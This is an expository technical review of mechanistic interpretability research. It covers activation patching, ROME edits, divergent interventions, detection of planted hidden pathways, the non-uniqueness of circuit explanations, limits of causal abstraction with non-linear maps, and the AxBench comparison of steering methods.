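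Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override what others contribute. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. ROME adds a matrix abᵀ to the layer's output weights. For a hidden activation x, this changes the output by (b·x)a, a multiple of the fixed vector a that depends only on x along the direction b. Patching along a single direction does nearly the same thing, so ROME, like patching, can use variation in x that the original weights ignored.

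"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions, and the two matched closely in layers 20 to 35. The interventions' success scores fell below 0.001 when the disconnected part of those directions, which has no effect on the model's output by itself, was removed. A successful ROME edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. ROME can still be a good editing method, because an edit is supposed to change what the model does.

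The study by Hase and colleagues is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. It also undermines the common practice of confirming a location by editing there. But it does not show that tracing fails to find where activations carry information about the fact during a run. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. The experiments cover short English prompts about simple facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

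### Activations the network never produces

The activation (0, 1) in the two-number example is out of distribution because no input produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) call this "divergence" and argue that it is common.

Part of the argument is that combining coordinates from different natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 r from the centre. The same thing happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, where every combination of natural values is natural.

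They also measured divergence in three published methods: adding a difference-in-means vector, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. Each method produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves. Divergence can be harmless, so this does not show that the studies reached wrong conclusions.

An intervention can produce activations that diverge from those the network normally produces. This divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies the activation x by a matrix W and Wv = 0, then W(x + v) = Wx, so adding v does not change the result. Divergence can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number. A patch may then combine a value of 5 with other values that normally occur only with 2, but the output will be the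 same because 5 and 2 are both positive.

In other cases, divergence changes how the network reaches its answer. Grant and colleagues give an example with four inputs and three ReLU units:

- Unit 1: ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2: ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the B activations should turn them into A:

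| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but a success rate of 100% would not show that they work through different units. One works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. The other works through unit 1, as one of the natural A activations does.

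Grant and colleagues suggest checking an edit by moving the edited activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. In this example, the edit that relied on unit 3 then stops working, but so does the other edit. Both edited activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, and the network answers B there. An activation can lie between natural ones and still be unlike any of them, so this check may also reject edits that work through a normal route.

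Divergence may also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives the intended answer in one context but an unrelated third answer in another. Without the edit, the second context would not have produced that third answer.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained distributed alignment search (DAS) with a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without lowering accuracy. They concede that the penalty does not rule out hidden routes, and that they have no general method for deciding which divergence is harmful.

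### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Liu and Chen set out to build such a method for the most common claim, that the model's own mechanism uses the edited activation. For this claim, they count divergence as pernicious if the model's answer depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. Nobody knows which edits cause pernicious divergence in an ordinary model, so they planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

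A planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is set slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero unless an intervention activates it, and the models' answers to the benchmark prompts stay the same. If an intervention produces the intended answer but the answer flips when the planted units are switched off, the intervention succeeded through the planted units, which are the wrong mechanism.

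One might expect to recognise these cases by how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at later layers instead:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range of values in natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run.
2. Repeat the edited run, but force every later neuron to stay within its range.
3. Divide the resulting loss in logit difference by the model's typical logit difference on natural prompts.

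For example, if the edit gives a logit difference of 3, forcing neurons into range reduces it to 0.5, and the typical difference is 2.5, then HPC is (3 − 0.5)/2.5 = 1. A score near zero would mean the answer hardly depended on unusual neuron values.

They tested the detectors on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. The table gives the AUROC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes among all successful edits, as a range over the models and tasks. The last column is for a version of HPC that first moves later activations towards similar natural ones, so it can also reveal unusual combinations of normal values.

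| What the planted pathway does | Distance from nearest natural activation | HPC | HPC with natural combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds new, normally silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Drives one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Drives 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Drives 128 neurons, each within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

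Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying edits that used a planted pathway, because these edits tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes often require larger changes.

HPC's high scores in the top three rows are less impressive than they look, because those pathways push neurons out of their normal range, which HPC was designed to detect. HPC was unreliable on the bottom row, which is the harder test. Checking combinations helped on most models and tasks, but on the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

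The planted pathways also show that an optimiser can readily find shortcuts. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successful interventions worked mainly through that pathway. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, with the penalty still in place, at least 92% of the remaining successes depended mainly on planted pathways.

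These results don't show how common such shortcuts are in models that nobody has tampered with, so Liu and Chen applied HPC to the original models and looked for scores above 1. At most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods had such scores. The main exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, again barred from the most obvious directions. On verb agreement, about 30% of its roughly 150 successes scored above 1.

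This is reassuring about whether standard methods use pathways that push single neurons out of range, since the same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used planted pathways of that kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that used normal values in unusual combinations. The check also examined only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would not directly reveal a route through attention heads. Self-repair is another complication, because later components may compensate when HPC restricts a neuron.

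### Checking the route as well as the answer

A useful first check is to patch the whole activation and compare the result with that of patching along one direction. Another is to remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. In GPT-2's MLP, either check would have cast doubt on the direction that DAS found.

Researchers can also use replacement values that occur naturally, which rules out extreme edits such as multiplying a latent by 15. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this, along with null edits and edits of matched size. But natural values are not enough on their own. The diagonal patch in the two-number example used a value from a real run, and only its combination with the rest of the activation was new. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) therefore advises researchers to record the activations their interventions create, as well as the outputs.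 Researchers should also check whether later neurons leave their normal ranges, since distance from natural activations did so poorly in Liu and Chen's tests.

Choosing directions without optimising for the output also helps. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides the residual stream into parts that vary as independently as possible. The method would not choose the two diagonals in the two-number example, because a run's position along one fully determines its position along the other.

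The most direct evidence comes from tracing the pathway in unedited runs. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction found by DAS, as the IOI circuit predicts. They also calculated the direction that would most strongly shift the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The DAS direction therefore connects the heads that supply the information with the heads that use it, even without the edit.

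Finally, researchers need to test an edit on prompts other than those used to find it. In Grant and colleagues' extended network, an edit looked harmless until the context changed. Nobody can test every context, but a researcher who edits the baseball latent can at least check prompts about other sports and prompts unrelated to sport.

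## What theory says interventions can and cannot settle

Even when an edit works through the network's normal route, the result can fit several explanations. In the example of a network that adds three numbers, no swap could distinguish a layer that stores x + y from one that stores x and y separately. Researchers have since counted how often explanations fit equally well in small networks, and proved that some of these cases are unavoidable.

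### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep, although many leave no path from input to output. Of the resulting circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run on their own.

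The researchers then tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. The search kept an interpretation only if the gates assigned to later neurons were consistent with it. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

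Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR has several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their intermediate steps to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

The tests were informative, since they rejected the vast majority of possible circuits. The totals also depend on the counting method, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. But choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

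In further experiments, the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 for the search that started from circuits and 8 for the one that started from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These are underestimates, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

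XOR is an unusually easy test for a wrong explanation to pass, because it has only four possible inputs. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to the unchanged earlier layers.

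*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports findings that suggest the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report, in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.

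Some of these alternatives may reflect how the network works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a case in which several parallel pathways produce the same answer during written reasoning, each using a different part of the text. A complete explanation would include all the pathways, but that would not resolve a conflict between two explanations that assign different algorithms to the same neurons.

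Such ties matter for a claim about which algorithm the network uses. But Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. One stricter standard they suggest would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving anything out.

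### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for variables only along linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. In a more general test, a researcher passes activations through any reversible function φ, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, and maps them back with φ⁻¹.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If φ can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

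- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is with all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has infinitely many activations that lead to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

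These are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when a model has a very large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

The network that adds x, y and z illustrates why the theorem holds. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (2, 5, 9). Suppose φ assigns a unique number to each activation that an input can produce, and writes that number in every coordinate. If the base activation is number 17 and the source activation is number 42, they become (17, 17) and (42, 42). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (42, 17), which no input produces.

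Because no input produces this pair, the researcher is free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The two numbers identify both inputs, and therefore determine what any proposed algorithm would answer after the swap:

- If the algorithm adds x and y first, the answer should be (2 + 5) + 3 = 10, so φ⁻¹ sends (42, 17) to an unused activation that makes the later layers output 10.
- If it adds y and z first, the answer should be (5 + 9) + 1 = 15, so φ⁻¹ sends the same pair to an activation that leads to 15.

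The same trick works for every pair of inputs. In effect, φ is an enormous lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them. The large probes that learned random part-of-speech tags had a similar problem, because they could supply the answers themselves.

### How flexible maps behave in practice

The theorem shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be learned. They used reversible neural networks for φ and measured accuracy on examples held out from training.

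One task, taken from the study that introduced DAS, was to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the network's third layer, so the network seemed to stop storing the variables in an accessible form there. But accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, and the most flexible map reached over 80% even on untrained networks. No map did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their φ.

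Another task had two equivalent solutions, "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)". The second fitted the trained network better with linear maps, particularly in later layers, but both fitted almost perfectly with non-linear maps, so the test could not distinguish them.

The researchers then studied the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised models of all four sizes with perfect accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, even though these never learned the task.

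In the largest model, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that this means the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

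Those test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When the test sentences contained only new names, even complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. The earlier test, with new sentences but familiar names, had therefore been too easy.

### Restricting the map and predicting new behaviour

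Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the theorem to an old philosophical debate in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the map would in principle let someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

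In one example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and judges whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The child could check whether the shapes match, check whether the faces match, and compare the results. Alternatively, the child could record whether the shapes match and compute the final answer directly. Those two values determine whether the faces match, so a reversible relabelling turns the second method into the first. Most people would still say that the methods differ.

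Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to our expectation that a good explanation should predict what happens on inputs beyond those used to construct it. If the child compares the pairs step by step and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A lookup table built from shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

This is also their argument for restricting the map. An explanation is more likely to extend to new inputs if its variables match quantities that the network can use, and later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. A rotation was enough to find the step-by-step algorithm in a network trained on the matching task. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as one with prices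 in a different currency.

Linear maps are not always the right choice. Small recurrent networks can store the position of a symbol in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but this may partly be because most researchers look only for linearly stored ones.

The theorem therefore means that a high score from a very flexible map is almost no evidence on its own, but it does not refute results from linear maps. Testing on new kinds of input is the more convincing remedy, because it distinguished the trained model from the random one. But Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm in that experiment, so it does not show that testing on new inputs can also distinguish between two algorithms in the same trained model.

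### Patching one component at a time

Kadu and colleagues show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that explanations can remain tied even without flexible maps, because ordinary patching reaches only some of the network's possible states.

Suppose component A feeds into component B, and a single number summarises the output of each. In the clean run, both numbers are 0. If a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output as half of A's. If the researcher patches B, A stays at 0 because it comes earlier. Consider two hypotheses about how the logit difference y depends on the outputs a and b:

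| Intervention | State (a, b) | y = a + b | y = a + b + a(b − a/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 and let B recompute | (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Set B to 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 2 and hold B at 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Set both to 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 6 |

The hypotheses agree whenever the researcher patches only one component, no matter which value is used. Patching A moves the state along the line b = a/2, and patching B moves it along the line a = 0. The additional term a(b − a/2) is zero on both lines. In general, if B recomputes as b = ma + c and A's clean value is a₀, the hidden interaction is

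g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Adding any multiple of g to a hypothesis doesn't change its predictions for single patches, but it can greatly change other predictions. In the table, raising B from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the logit difference under both hypotheses when A is 0. When A is 2, it adds 2 under the simpler hypothesis and 6 under the other. A researcher who measured B's effect once and reused the number elsewhere in the circuit could be badly wrong.

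### How much single patches leave open

Suppose y is a polynomial of degree at most three in a and b. It has ten coefficients, one for each of 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a straight line, y becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients. Two lines would therefore give 8 constraints, but they cross at the clean state and share one constraint there, so only 7 are independent. The other 3 dimensions remain undetermined, so hypotheses that remain tied can differ by any linear combination of g, a·g and b·g.

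With k components, a cubic has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients, while the k lines provide only 3k + 1 independent constraints:

| Components | Coefficients | Fixed by single patches | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

These percentages describe the range of possible hypotheses, not the share of a network's behaviour that patching misses. All 40 undetermined dimensions could be irrelevant in a real circuit. Patching every combination of four values per component would determine them, but that takes 4² = 16 combinations for two components and 4⁵ = 1,024 for five.

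The counts also assume that B responds to A along a straight line. If the response is curved, fewer polynomials can be zero everywhere along it. Kadu and colleagues prove that, for the normalisation steps they analyse, the simplest hidden interaction has degree five. For simple versions of the softmax function in attention, no polynomial interaction is completely hidden.

### Weak evidence in real models

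In real networks, single patches should therefore rarely miss an interaction completely, but they may still provide only weak evidence about it. Kadu and colleagues checked this in 185 runs on GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run summarised the outputs of two attention layers as one number per layer. They estimated g from the states that single patches reached, without using the model's answers, then compared the size of g on those states with its size when they patched both layers.

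Every cubic interaction was at least partly detectable in every run. But in 171 of the 185 runs, the average square of g was more than ten times larger under joint patching, so the predictions of two hypotheses that differed by this term would typically be over three times as far apart. In 180 runs, this ratio was higher for g than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

This is good evidence that joint patching would reveal the interaction more easily, but not that the interaction exists. The runs also shared prompts and tasks, and the researchers chose the analysis after looking at the data. Such comparisons depend on the range of patched values too. When only the single patches went beyond the values found in other prompts, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain an interaction that joint patching constrained less well, compared with only 9 when the ranges matched.

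Liu and Chen cite a study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

### A direct test on the indirect-object circuit

The direct way to find out whether B's effect carries over is to measure it again after changing A. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, with 0 standing for a component's clean output. Kadu and colleagues calculate

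T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after the change to A, and the second is its original effect. T is zero if the two effects are equal. In the table of two hypotheses, T is (4 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 0 for the simple hypothesis and (6 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 4 for the other. Single patches don't give Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), so the test needs two more runs for each combination of values.

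The researchers applied this to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, with S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B. They tested 12 pairs of heads on three prompts and kept the 31 of 36 cases that had a clear enough signal and ran without errors. For each case, they tried 256 combinations of patched outputs and took the root mean square of T. In the median case, this was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual combinations could deviate more, and the largest deviation in each case had a median of 17.4%.

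Single patches could not have established this. A cubic fitted to the single-patch data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010.

They then preregistered two limits on the size of T and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. T stayed below 0.10 logits in all eight templates, but this limit was lenient, at more than ten times the earlier median. T also stayed below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect, or roughly 6.5% of its typical effect.

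The plan also required a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. It was inconclusive because most values for those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise. Since the plan required every criterion to be met, Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory.

The small value of T is reassuring for anyone who reuses measurements of these name movers, but it is weak evidence about other circuits. Name movers are near the end of the network and add their output directly to the residual stream, so few later layers can combine it with the output of the S-inhibition heads in a complicated way. Heads in earlier layers may interact more. The test also fixed the name mover's output, so it did not cover the main connection in the proposed circuit, which is the S-inhibition heads' influence on where the name movers attend.

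## Steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and simple vectors

Someone who only wants to control a model may not need to know which explanation is right. Control is also easier to test than mechanism, because the result appears in the model's output. Raising a latent can make a model write about hair or war, but a researcher might get the same text by prompting the model, fine-tuning it briefly, or adding a vector that takes seconds to compute.

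### The AxBench test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on the same concepts. It used the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models, at layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. The concepts came from labels of SAE latents in Neuronpedia, a public database, with 500 labels for each layer. Language models had written these labels from the texts that most strongly activated each latent. Some labels name a clear topic, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", while others are vague, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

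Each concept had 144 training examples. In half of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered an ordinary instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other half were Gemma's answers to other instructions, with no concept added. The data cost less than a cent per concept.

In the detection half of the benchmark, each method scores about 72 new texts by how strongly they express the concept. Some are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. If the concept is baseball, a hard negative might mention a pitcher of lemonade.

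In the steering half, the model answers ten everyday instructions at 14 different steering strengths. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. GPT-4o mini judged every response, giving 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept (c), whether it relates to the instruction (i) and whether it is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

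score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a response that repeats "baseball" a hundred times scores 0, as does a good answer that leaves out the concept.

In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was positive feelings and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model wrote warmly about birds' beaks and received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With the SAE latent amplified, the model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants and received ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Another method's vector produced gibberish, which scored 0.

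### How each method gets its vector

Most of the methods add the same vector to the activation at every token, x′ = x + s·w, and differ only in how they find the direction w:

- Difference-in-means uses the gap between the positive and negative averages.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which activations on the positive examples vary most.
- Linear artificial tomography (LAT) pairs activations at random, scales each pair's difference to length one, and takes the direction along which these differences vary most.
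- The linear probe uses the weights of its classifier, trained on single tokens.
- The supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained so that adding it makes the positive responses more probable.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one vector for both detection and steering.
- The SAE method uses the decoder direction of the latent whose label supplied the concept.
- SAE-A uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training examples.

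ReFT-r1 learns a vector w and gives each token a detection score a = ReLU(w·x), where x is the token's activation. During training, it adds w to every activation, multiplied by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. The loss is low if this makes the positive response probable and if tokens outside the top k have scores near zero. The same vector therefore has to detect the concept in a few tokens and make the model more likely to express it.

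LoRA, LoReFT and prompting do not add a fixed vector. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small, input-dependent edit to the model's activations. For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and the researchers put this instruction before the user's request.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the SAE, with ties counted as half.

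| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 89.0% | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 43.1% | 0.652 |
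| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| SSV | 0.026 | 34.3% | 0.912 |
| Bag of words | – | – | 0.914 |

An average of 0.165 usually means that many responses failed completely. For example, a method would average 0.165 if 11% of its responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Difference-in-means scored higher than the SAE but far below prompting. Its lead over the SAE was clear at the earlier layer of each model and slight at the later layer. In the smaller model, the scores were 0.297 against 0.177 at the earlier layer and 0.178 against 0.151 at the later one.

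Prompting worked much better on the larger model (about 1.07) than on the smaller one (about 0.71). ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, with 0.633 against 0.698, but scored far below prompting on the larger model.

Using SAE labels as the concepts helps SAEs because every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. But the labels describe the texts that activate a latent, and some are wrong. If a latent labelled "coffee" responds to any word beginning with "coff", amplifying it may not produce text about coffee. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem, because its training data come from the label and it never uses the latent. A low SAE score can therefore come from a bad latent or from a bad label on a good one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels at least partly explain the SAEs' low scores.

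The detection scores also call for caution, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. A trained detector could rely partly on differences in style between the two models. For a concept related to code, the positives also answered coding questions, while most negatives did not. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, scored 0.914. Difference-in-means, which uses the activations, scored less than 0.03 higher. Shortcuts like these help methods that learn from the training examples but not an SAE latent chosen by its label.

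Even so, SAE latents did badly under conditions closer to ordinary text. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference-in-means and from 0.77 to 0.28 for SAEs.

### Good detectors that steer badly

SAE-A tests the dictionary separately from its labels by choosing the latent that best detects each concept. This raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAEs' poor detection came from using the wrong latent when the dictionary often contained a much better one. But the better detectors did not improve steering, where the score was 0.157 with SAE-A and 0.165 with the latents chosen by label.

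The linear probe is a more extreme case because it was among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 on steering. One likely reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the text is about baseball and 0 if not, and n is unrelated background that varies from text to text. The average activation for baseball texts minus the average for other texts is (1, 0), because n has the same average in both groups. A good probe uses (1, −1), since subtracting the second number from the first leaves c. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which baseball never affects. If later layers use that number for something else, the model's output may get worse.

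The same reasoning applies to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) cite brain-imaging research to argue that weights useful for detecting a signal may also reflect other things. They therefore treat a latent's decoder direction, not its encoder weights, as the feature the SAE has learned.

The probe's steering score may also understate how well a probe can steer. For methods that can both detect concepts and steer, Wu and colleagues chose training settings based on how well the methods detected concepts, so those settings were not necessarily the best for steering.

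AxBench also tested clamping, the SAE steering method Templeton and colleagues had used, which sets a latent to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount of its direction. Clamping averaged 0.088, about half the score of adding. Jørgensen and Hansen later got much higher scores with clamping, so the AxBench result does not settle which method is better.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

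Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. Their output score, which measures a latent's effect on the model's next token, takes about six seconds per latent to compute. They repeated the steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model and dropped every latent whose output score was below a threshold:

| SAE latents used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
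| Repeated test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods, but some of the gain came from repeating the test, before they removed any latents. At layer 31, the repeated test accounts for 0.247 of the total gain of 0.330, and the filter for only 0.083. The filter mattered more at layer 20, where it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

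Several changes could explain the higher starting point. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, drew different instructions and tried stronger edits. They also averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise a score but never lower it. For example, if one response is rated 2, 2 and 0 and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both score 0 under AxBench's method, but their average ratings of 1, 2 and 1 give 3/(1 + ½ + 1) = 1.2.

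Arad and colleagues compared their SAE scores with AxBench's published figures for ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401) and LoRA (0.602 and 0.580), but did not rerun the other methods under the new conditions. The evidence that filtering helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that SAEs now match these methods.

The filtered SAE score also covers only the concepts whose latent passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts at each layer. In Arad and colleagues' random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Filtering is useful for finding any latents that steer well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept whose latent was removed.

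In a separate test, the researchers counted how often steered text contained any of the 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours. Filtering latents by output score roughly doubled this count, while removing latents at random made no significant difference. Random removal is a good control, but the count uses the same tokens as the output score, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. AxBench's judge is more independent because it checks for the concept, whatever words express it.

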